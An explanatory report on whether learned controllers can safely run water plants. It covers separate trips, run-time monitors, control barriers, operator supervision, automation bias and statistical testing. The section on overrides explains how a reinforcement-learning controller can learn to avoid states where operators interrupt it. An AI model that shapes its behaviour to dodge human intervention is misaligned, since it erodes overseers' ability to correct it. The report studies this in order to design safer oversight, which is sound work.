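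The risk would be greater still if the learned controller also used that analyser. A reading stuck too low would make the controller raise the dose and would prevent both the alarm and the trip from activating. If this fault caused all the overdoses, only the size of the pump would protect customers, and an overdose would reach them about once in ten years. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, warns that an organisation is "deluding itself" about its risk if it misunderstands what each layer includes. The boundary has to include the sensor and everything else the layer needs to work.

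The utility would also need a separate calculation for underdosing. A small pump does not prevent it, so with the same operator and trip, an underdose would occur once in 1,000 years. To meet the target, the utility would need a trip ten times more reliable or another independent layer. Stopping the dosing pump would not correct an underdose, so this trip would have to stop the water or start a backup pump.

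These sums depend on how often the controller makes dangerous errors, so it is not quite true that nobody needs to trust it. If it made one every month instead of every year, customers would receive an overdose 12 times as often with the same protection. Engineers do not need to understand why the errors happen, but they need a credible upper limit on their rate. They could assume a high rate and buy stronger protection, then count how often the controller triggers it and investigate each occasion as a failure.

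### Checking commands while the plant runs

A trip usually stops something, but run-time assurance checks each command and can intervene earlier, keeping the plant running. In the Simplex architecture, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the plant and a simple, proven one stands by. A monitor has to switch to the simple controller some distance before the danger point, because a backup that takes over too late may be unable to bring the plant back to safety.

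Shielding is a related method that corrects individual commands. The shield passes safe commands and replaces unsafe ones with permitted alternatives, but leaves the learned controller in control. Either method could use a monitor that an engineer can read and test, and such a monitor could be part of EASA's delegated oversight.

A storage tank shows how to calculate the switching point. It overflows at 5.0 metres, its level rises by at most 0.12 metres a minute, and its inlet valve takes five minutes to close. In the worst case, water keeps entering at the full rate until the valve has shut, which adds 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 metres. The monitor must therefore start closing the valve at 4.4 metres, whatever command the learned controller sends.

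Acting at 4.4 metres is early enough only if the sensor is perfect and the monitor checks continuously. If the sensor could read 0.05 metres low and the monitor checked once a minute, the utility should subtract another 0.05 + 0.12 metres and set the monitor to act at 4.23 metres. An operator would need much more warning. To leave 15 minutes for the whole response, including closing the valve, the alarm would have to sound at 3.2 metres, when the tank was less than two-thirds full. It would probably sound so often in ordinary use that operators would stop taking it seriously.

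A control barrier makes the limit gradual. Let *x* be the state of the plant and *h*(*x*) a safety margin that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may use only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

where α is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin can shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. If it starts at *h*₀, it is still at least *h*₀e^(−α*t*) after time *t*, so it never falls below zero.

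For the tank, engineers could set *h* = 4.4 − *L*, where *L* is the level in metres, and let the controller slow the filling pump. With α at 0.2 per minute, the level may rise by no more than 0.2 × (4.4 − *L*) metres a minute. It can rise at the full 0.12 metres a minute up to a level of 3.8 metres, at 0.08 metres a minute at 4.0 metres, and not at all at 4.4 metres. The pump slows gradually as the tank fills, and the trip at 4.4 metres remains in case the pump does not respond.

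The guarantee holds only if the equation describes the real tank and a permitted command is always available. For instance, if the pump takes several minutes to slow down, the engineers have to include that delay in the margin.

Accidents have taught tank owners the value of separate protection. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank's level gauge had stuck, and its independent high-level switch did not work either, so the separate layer gave no protection. Until then, overfill protection at fuel depots had ranged from simple manual systems to fully automatic ones independent of the gauge, according to UKOPA (2025), a British pipeline operators' association. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from the British safety regulator HSE, reports that investigators recommended a high-integrity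 system to prevent overfilling.

### Results from data centres, factories and robots

Google's data centres were an early large-scale trial of learned control. In 2016, the company used a system that only recommended cooling settings. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so Google let a new version apply the settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the safeguards between that version and the equipment.

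Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against operators' safety constraints. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own constraints. If the learned system broke a constraint, conventional rules could take over smoothly. Operators could also switch out of AI control at any time.

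Energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, even though Google had confined the system to a narrow operating range. Gamble and Gao call this restriction a trade-off between risk and reward. They do not report how often the checks blocked a command, so the savings suggest that a controller with such checks can be useful but are weaker evidence that the checks were reliable. Overheated servers are also much less dangerous than undisinfected water.

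A more recent system controls polymer production at several car-parts factories. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* that it manages more than 200 pairs of models on ten production lines. One model in each pair predicts how the process will respond, and the other is a reinforcement-learning policy that chooses the settings. A conventional PID controller always runs in parallel and takes over if the policy is unavailable, produces an out-of-range setting or is overridden by an operator.

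The learned policies scored 10% to 25% higher than well-tuned PID control on a standard measure of how comfortably a process stays within its specifications. The company reports that they have caused no safety incidents since it began using the system in 2023. It produced these figures itself, without an outside audit. The PID controller is a fallback for production, but it would not protect against a faulty sensor if it shared that sensor with the policy.

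The system retrains its models about three times per product each quarter. Under the draft medicines rules, every new version would need an assessment and probably new tests. Process safety engineers would have less to check, because a new version does not alter a separate guard. They would mainly need to confirm that the new version made dangerous errors no more often than the previous one and could not create a hazard the guard was not designed for.

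Researchers have also tested when a backup should hand control back to the learned controller. If it does so too early, the learned controller may repeat its mistake, and control may keep switching between the two. Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, let the learned controller resume only after the backup has recovered more ground than the learned controller could lose in one bad action. A simulated robot reached its goal in all 20 runs with this rule and in 18 of 20 without it.

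They then ran 24 trials with a 6,000-kilogram robot on asphalt and soft ground. The supervisor switched to the backup eight times, and each time the backup recovered and returned control. This is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 31%, while a SIL 1 function may fail at most 10% of the time. The mathematical guarantee does not show that the backup meets this limit, because it assumes exact knowledge of the robot's state, and Heydari Shahna and colleagues do not claim to have verified its conditions for the real machine.

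*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of keeping simulated balancing and flying machines within a safety limit. One was a guard that predicted the result of each action and substituted a proven backup command if the prediction crossed the limit. The other was a policy trained to respect the limit only on average, which had violation rates of up to 35%. This is a good argument against relying on penalties during training, since even a low average number of violations can include one that harms people.

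Their most complex machine, a simulated drone with 12 state variables, failed the mathematical check that the backup would always move it towards safety. The trained policy still flew it without ever needing the backup. A utility could easily mistake such a record for proof of good protection. A backup may go unused because the controller is good, yet be unable to help when the controller makes a mistake.

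### What the standards say about AI

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024) notes that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend. Keeping AI out of the safety function avoids much of this problem.

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024. Its Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives an example classification of AI by its connection to a safety function. AI at level A operates inside the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs the safety function to act. At level D, AI is separated well enough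 from the safety function to have no effect on it.

A learned dosing controller whose mistakes trigger a trip would normally belong at level C, but the example scheme allows continued learning in service only at level D. The scheme therefore supports more caution than the idea that the learned part need not be trusted. Separate protection reduces the evidence needed for a controller, but some is still needed if the controller can increase how often the protection has to act.

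The technical report recommends many of the same designs, including a conventional backup, a supervisor that confines the AI to safe limits, and control barriers. It describes methods but sets no requirements that a supplier could be certified against. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them. According to DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, the arrangement process safety engineers prefer.

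TS 22440 was still unfinished in mid-2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which is to contain worked examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April. In June, BSI's *ART/1*, the British committee's list of work, still showed the specification as a proposal. Utilities can already apply IEC 61511 to a conventional trip because that standard does not depend on how the controller above the trip works.

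### Where separate protection can fail

A guard works only if its limit is right. If the utility installed a bigger filling pump and the tank's level could rise by 0.2 metres a minute, closing the valve at 4.4 metres would no longer prevent an overflow. The tank would be full in three minutes, two minutes before the valve finished closing. The Oregon utility's minimum chlorine setpoint, which was too low for cold water, was a similar error. Supporters reply that somebody has to work out the safe limits for any controller, learned or not. Reviewing one number and the reasons for it is far easier than reviewing 300,000 weights, provided that change control covers the guard as well as the controller.

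A guard also needs accurate readings. Engineers often install three sensors and act when any two indicate danger. If each has a 0.01 chance of having failed and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two have failed is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.0003. That figure is too low if three identical analysers sit in the same dirty water, because they can foul together. Using sensors that work on different principles helps, as does checking their readings against a laboratory sample.

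Limits that are too tight also cause problems. If each of Guelph's 35 facilities tripped needlessly once a year, the city would have a shutdown about every ten days. Staff who see many false trips may bypass the equipment, which leaves the plant with less protection than a looser limit would have given. The Indian edition of TR 5469 warns that simple output limits can also restrict a learned controller so much that it merely imitates the limiter, leaving little reason to install it. Google started with narrow limits and planned to widen them as the technology matured.

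A more basic criticism is that a guard covers only the hazards its designers thought of. A learned controller may find unusual ways to run a plant, as the German heating policy did when it repeatedly switched its heat store between charging and discharging. In a water main, opening and closing valves quickly can cause pressure surges that burst pipes, even if every valve position is within its limits. Designers can best address this criticism by studying what the equipment could do under any sequence of commands, instead of predicting the controller's choices. They would then find the danger of rapid switching and could limit how fast the valves move.

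Staying within safe limits does not guarantee good service. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran a learned heating controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. It saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy, against 18.1% for a more conventional predictive controller, though the uncertainty was too large to show which saved more. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. None of this would have triggered a safety trip. The utility would still have to test ordinary performance, but the tests would carry less risk if the guard reliably prevented dangerous mistakes.

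The hardest condition to meet is a safe state, because a water supply or a hospital's ventilation cannot stop as a chemical reactor usually can. Process safety engineers can answer that a safe state may keep the service running, for example with a fixed dose at a lower flow, supply from a storage tank, or ventilation at a constant speed. Each of these works only for a limited time or in certain conditions, so the plant needs enough storage or spare equipment to last until somebody arrives. If a utility has neither, a better monitor won't help, because it would have nothing safe to switch to.

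## Can people supervise many controllers and take over in time?

Storage and spare equipment give an operator time to deal with a failing plant. The operator still has to notice the failure, be free to respond, take control correctly and remember how to run the plant by hand. The agencies that want a person in charge expect training and good design to make this possible. Process safety engineers assume that an operator's response reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, and market regulators do not rely on anyone to stop a bad order in time.

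### Noticing that something is wrong

Automation bias leads people to miss problems because the automation did not flag them (omission errors) and to follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it (commission errors).

Psychologists first studied these errors in aviation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency, which is poor monitoring of automation that usually works. Volunteers were bad at spotting the automation's failures when they had several tasks to do at once, but very efficient when monitoring was their only task.

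In a follow-up with twelve people, the automation worked 87.5% of the time for half of them, and its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the rest. Only the people whose automation had constant reliability monitored it badly, and moving the display to the centre of the screen did not help. Utilities want to buy a steadily reliable controller, but its operators may be the least likely to notice when it fails.

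Linda Skitka and colleagues put 80 students on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it responded much less often than those who used only the instruments (Aviation Today, 2000). But people with an aid did modestly better when it worked properly, according to *Automation*, a NASA-funded report from this line of research.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed as many events as people working alone and were as likely to follow wrong directives. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong directives, but no less likely to miss events. The awareness that Article 14 is meant to encourage might therefore help people reject bad advice, but not help them notice a problem when an alarm fails to sound.

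Experience gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

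Those figures measure how people react to bad advice, not how often a real product would mislead them. A good controller would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, so it would lead to fewer bad decisions but also give operators fewer chances to learn to doubt it.

More recent work finds the same bias, but its size varies a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often people at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public switched to an AI's wrong answer. The rates were 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not test omission errors, which matter more in a quiet control room.

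People seem to defer to AI more when checking or correcting it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. It adds that showing them the AI's reasons does not consistently help and can increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

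For a waterworks, this is a reason to display an independent chlorine reading next to the recommended dose, rather than an explanation of why the model chose that dose. Operators could then check the recommendation at a glance. They probably wouldn't check it 96 times a day if each check meant opening three other screens.

A utility could also measure the bias in its own staff. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, counts the cases in which someone makes a correct judgment and then abandons it after seeing a wrong suggestion. A utility could do the same in tests with planted errors by having operators write down a dose before they see the model's.

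### Too many alarms

Plants use alarms so that nobody has to watch everything, but alarms can come faster than people can read them. On 24 July 1994, lightning upset several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff kept parts of the plant running for about five hours. During that time, liquid built up in a vessel because its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into pipework that was not built for it. A pipe failed, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the resulting cloud exploded.

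According to the British safety regulator's investigation, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. One of those alarms could have led them to the overfilled vessel, but they had little chance of finding it.

EEMUA 191, a widely used guide later published by an association of engineering equipment users, suggests limits on the number of alarms per operator: an average of no more than one every ten minutes in normal running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Even shared equally between two people, the Milford Haven alarms came at more than 12 times the limit for a major upset.

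Learned controllers could help by grouping alarms that have the same cause, but they could also add alarms of their own. If each of Guelph's 35 facilities had a learned controller that raised one alarm at the start of a storm, a single on-call operator would receive 35 alarms on top of any from pumps and analysers. Engineers therefore have to limit the alarm rate across the whole city, because a rate that is reasonable at each site can be unmanageable in total.

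### How many plants one person can cover

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divided the time a robot works usefully after each command by the time a person has to spend on it. If the robot keeps working while it has the person's attention, the formula becomes

fan-out = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

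Suppose a treatment plant can run for 55 minutes without attention and then needs an operator for five. The fan-out, or the number of plants one operator can handle, is 55/5 + 1 = 12. The operator spends five minutes on each plant in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again.

That schedule has no slack. If a cold snap causes problems at all 12 plants at once, the operator deals with the first immediately, but the last waits 11 × 5 = 55 minutes, and its problem may have become an accident by then.

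Calls can overlap even without a shared cause. For the middle column, the table assumes that both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 55 and five minutes. For the last column, it assumes that every call takes exactly five minutes.

| Plants per operator | Average wait when calls are random | Wait for the last plant when all call at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
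| 6 | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 12 | 11 minutes | 55 minutes |

If an operator must deal with a plant's problem within 15 minutes to keep it safe, one operator can cover only three plants in an emergency that affects them all, rather than the fan-out of 12. This emergency limit depends on the deadline and the time the operator spends on each problem, so a controller that could run unattended for ten hours would raise the fan-out to 121 but leave the limit at three.

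In Olsen and Wood's robot simulations, attention time also rose with the number of robots, because people took longer to check which robot needed help and to remember what it was doing. Attention time also includes solving the problem and giving the command. Olsen and Wood's first estimates of unattended time were too high, partly because people stepped in early when they did not trust a robot to sort out a problem.

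*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. It distinguishes how long a robot can run by itself from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The actual time sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the number a person manages falls further below that limit as the supervisor's estimate gets less accurate. Reported teams range from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots.

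### What happened to Waymo in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer in streets that were already jammed.

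Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, each lasting at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so some stopped more than once. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage.

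The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The shortage of human attention therefore also affected a second safeguard, the hotline for outsiders to report problems, when they needed it most.

Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. This seems right, because each request may have been sensible for a single car, and the trouble came from hundreds of cars following the same cautious rule at once. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

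When human approval could not keep up, Waymo's main remedy was to have the cars ask for it less often. The company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark junctions need not contact anyone. It also promised better emergency procedures. Removing human approval may well be safe at a junction that the cars can already cross, but that decision should be based on evidence about the cars, not on the length of the queue of requests.

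Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. They answer requests and do not monitor the cars continuously. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reports that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October and that the company planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 467 workers on duty. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to the advocacy site Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule.

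These ratios are of little use for judging safety without the number and length of the requests. US Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven self-driving companies how often people intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the fan-out or the likely wait in an emergency.

The senator's report also describes a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The company had said that its software could reject such advice. A person who answers one question after another, with only a camera view of each scene, can introduce mistakes as well as catch them.

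Water plants would face surges of the same kind, because storms, power cuts and cold weather affect a whole city at once. If Guelph's 35 facilities each needed five minutes of one operator's time at once, the last would wait 170 minutes. The facilities also share pipes, so an operator who restarted one pumping station without checking the others could lower the pressure somewhere else. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed a similar problem with robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and warned that they may be hard to clear if remote staff deal with each car separately.

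### Taking over in time

Handing control from a machine to a person is risky in itself. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, argue that a safe handover is the essential test for highly automated nuclear plants. They warn that the machine may request help too late, the person may take over without knowing the state of the plant, or the transfer may remain incomplete. An incomplete transfer occurred at the Arkansas Nuclear One power station in 2010, when staff did not finish switching the control rods from automatic to manual control and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

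The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which designers relied on people to take over and the takeover failed. Boeing's MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The original design used one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem and switch off the electric motor that moved the tail.

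Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still rated the failure "major", two classes below "catastrophic".

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unexpected tail movements without simulating the sensor failure that might cause them. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews therefore had to find one problem among several alarms, a much harder task than the one Boeing had tested.

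Both aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The captain of the first countered MCAS more than 20 times without identifying it. The second crew found the override and switched off the motor, but the fault had created conditions in which the override no longer worked. The aircraft was by then flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

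Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when automation hands over a manageable problem. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of the flight's Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings disagreed. The aircraft was still flying normally, and valid readings returned within about a minute.

The captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning restarted. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but did not work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection,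 and all 228 people aboard died. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

The captain had to understand a failure that was already under way, using instruments that were part of it, and a resting pilot might have to do the same under the reduced-crew plans. An operator woken by an alarm at night is in much the same position.

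The US Air Force took the opposite approach with the F-16 fighter. Since 2014, it has fitted the aircraft with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes control from the pilot. Fighter pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness in tight turns, and a pilot who has passed out cannot respond to a warning. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard.

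The system acts only at almost the last moment, after an alert pilot would have acted, so it seldom interferes with ordinary flying. The pilot can still cancel the manoeuvre. It has saved at least ten pilots, which is strong evidence that the human should not always have the final say.

It works because the hazard is easy to define and one response nearly always helps. When a storage tank is about to overflow, for example, closing the inlet valve is almost always right. A hospital ward may lack both features. More fresh air might protect patients from an infection inside the building but expose them to smoke from a fire next door, so somebody has to decide which danger is greater.

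Most plants also change more slowly than aircraft, which gives the human operator more time to respond. Suppose water spends 30 minutes in a contact chamber and an analyser just after the dosing point detects an overdose. If the alarm takes two minutes to confirm the reading and the on-call operator takes five to answer it, the operator has 23 minutes left to stop the flow remotely, which is reasonable. If the operator has to drive 25 minutes to the site, the overdosed water will leave the chamber before they arrive.

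Whether a person can respond in time also depends on where the analyser is. If it is at the chamber's outlet, as at Guelph's Emma Well, the affected water is already leaving when the alarm sounds, and only an automatic shutdown is fast enough. A utility can therefore work out in advance which faults leave time for a person to respond. It should time the full response, including travel, and add time for diagnosis unless the instruction is as simple as "stop the flow". Hurried diagnosis can make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

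### Whether operators keep their skills

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy work and leave people the difficult parts, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators then need more skill than before but get less practice.

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* may have measured such a loss. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

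Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed along with the technology, and nobody has shown that the loss of skill would persist after some practice. The result is still worrying because the Polish drop appeared within months, whereas a review cited in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* treats deskilling as a gradual, long-term risk. The drop also appeared in doctors who were still doing the examinations themselves, while operators of an unattended plant might go for much longer than those months without touching the controls.

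The skill of running a waterworks by hand may fade differently from the skill of spotting a faint growth on a video, because it depends less on attention and perception and more on knowing a procedure and where the valves are. A checklist can preserve some of that knowledge, but it cannot easily preserve a feel for how fast the chlorine level responds to a change of dose, which operators learn by making such changes. A utility could test how well operators keep these skills by switching off the learned controller for one shift a month and comparing their performance over a year with that of a group that runs the plant by hand more often.

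### When overrides change what the controller learns

If a controller keeps learning in service, an override can also affect its later behaviour. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) calls a learning program safely interruptible if interruptions do not lead it to avoid or seek out situations where people interrupt it. The program should learn the same policy it would have learned if nobody were going to step in.

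The outcome depends on how the program calculates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a score, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for taking action *a* in state *s*, and both adjust it towards a target after each step. Let *r* be the reward just received, *s*′ the next state and γ a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The targets are

Q-learning: *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over all actions *a*′

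Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that is actually taken next

An operator who intervenes changes the next action. This changes Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's, because Q-learning uses the best available action whether or not anybody takes it.

In a hypothetical example, a controller can either hold a water tank's level in the evening, which is worth 25 points in total, or let it fall to save electricity, which earns 10 points immediately. From the lower level, the controller's best next action is worth another 20 points, but half the time an operator intervenes and refills the tank at the expensive evening rate, which is worth only 4. Without discounting (γ = 1), Q-learning values letting the level fall at 10 + 20 = 30, more than the 25 for holding it, so the controller continues to let it fall. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and gets 10 + (20 + 4)/2 = 22, so the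 controller learns to hold the level and avoid the state in which the operator intervenes.

Sarsa's behaviour may look better here, because the operator probably had a reason for refilling the tank, but the program has learned only that a low level tends to lead to lower reward. If operators checked the tank only on weekdays, a program that could tell the days apart might learn to let the level fall at weekends. Q-learning avoids that problem but also learns nothing from the correction, so it would keep draining the tank and the operator would have to keep refilling it. If the utility wants water in reserve for firefighting, its engineers should include a minimum level in the reward or, better, enforce it as a separate limit.

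Orseau and Armstrong also showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified program calculates its target from the action it would have chosen without the interruption. Their result for Q-learning assumes that the program keeps trying every action in every state often enough. No water utility would allow that with chlorine dosing. The proof also does not automatically extend to large neural networks, which estimate scores instead of storing each one separately.

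Some engineers want controllers to learn from overrides. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that in robot training, a person often takes over when the robot makes a mistake, and the correction becomes training data. This can work well if the person intervened because the robot was wrong. But an operator may stop a pump because a contractor is working nearby, and a controller that learned from that override would copy a response to something it could not observe.

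Freezing the model stops it from changing during use but may only postpone the problem until the next retraining. The plant's records should therefore show who or what chose each action, and why a person intervened. If the log lists the dose the controller proposed instead of the one the operator used, even Q-learning will attribute the result to the wrong dose.

### Drills that nobody expects

Most of the evidence on supervision comes from cockpits, clinics and simulated robots, so it doesn't show how well operators would supervise learned controllers in a plant. Utilities could test this with unannounced drills at random times, including nights and holidays, with whoever was on duty. The people running the drill would introduce a fault on a simulator, or in a harmless part of the real plant with the separate protection active and a supervisor on site.

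Some faults should trigger no alarm, since omission errors are the ones that training has failed to reduce. Others should affect several sites at once. Assessors would record when someone noticed the fault, when that person took control, and when the plant was stable on its fallback. The pass mark for each fault would be the time available before harm, which engineers would calculate beforehand.

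*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that real oversight requires training with cases where the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding the system should not harm an operator's career. An operator who expects a reprimand for lost production will hesitate to override in a drill, and probably for longer in an emergency.

If operators passed such drills at night and with several plants failing together, the agencies would have much better grounds for relying on a person. If operators passed only on weekday mornings with one plant failing at a time, utilities would have good reason to limit remote supervision to those conditions and use automatic protection in all others.

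To show with 95% confidence that operators fail no more than one time in ten, a utility would need 29 drills in a row without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If operators failed once, it would need 46 drills in total. At one drill a month, 29 would take almost two and a half years, and by then some of the staff and probably the controller would have changed. Utilities with similar plants could get an answer sooner by pooling their results, if they reported failures too.

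## Can testing show that a learned controller is safe enough?

The arithmetic behind those 29 drills applies to the controller too. The rarer its dangerous mistakes have to be, the longer a utility must run it without seeing one to show that they are that rare. Medicines inspectors and aviation certifiers put a lot of weight on evidence gathered before use, but process safety engineers doubt that such evidence can ever be enough for a program nobody fully understands. Whether testing is enough depends largely on how low a failure rate the plant needs.

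### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose that a controller makes dangerous errors at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that an error in one hour doesn't affect the next. The probability that it makes none in *n* hours is

e^(−λ*n*)

If a particular λ would make a clean record less than 5% likely, engineers can rule that rate out with 95% confidence. The boundary is where e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λ*n* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

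highest plausible rate ≈ 3/*n*

If a controller runs for 30,000 hours without a dangerous error, we can be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one every 10,000 hours on average. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the test must run three times as long as the average time between errors that it is meant to show. For 99% confidence, it must run 4.6 times as long, as *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out for safety software. If one dangerous error occurs during the test, the multiple for 95% confidence rises from 3 to about 4.7.

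| Error rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time at one plant | Time at 100 alike plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The last row is aviation's limit on the rate of catastrophic failures. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, used the same exponential model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that nobody could measure such a rate by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if an observer has watched a program run for *t* hours without failing, and knows nothing else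 about it, they should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing.

A water utility may not need to demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation's. The layered protection described earlier reduced dangerous overdoses to one in 10,000 years, assuming the controller ordered one a year. To support that assumption with 95% confidence, the utility needs three failure-free plant-years, which is feasible. Without separate protection, the utility would have to show that the controller itself ordered no more than one dangerous overdose in 10,000 years. That would take 30,000 failure-free plant-years, or three centuries at 100 plants. Testing can therefore support the case for a controller that has good separate protection, but it can't replace that protection.

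### When the hours stop counting

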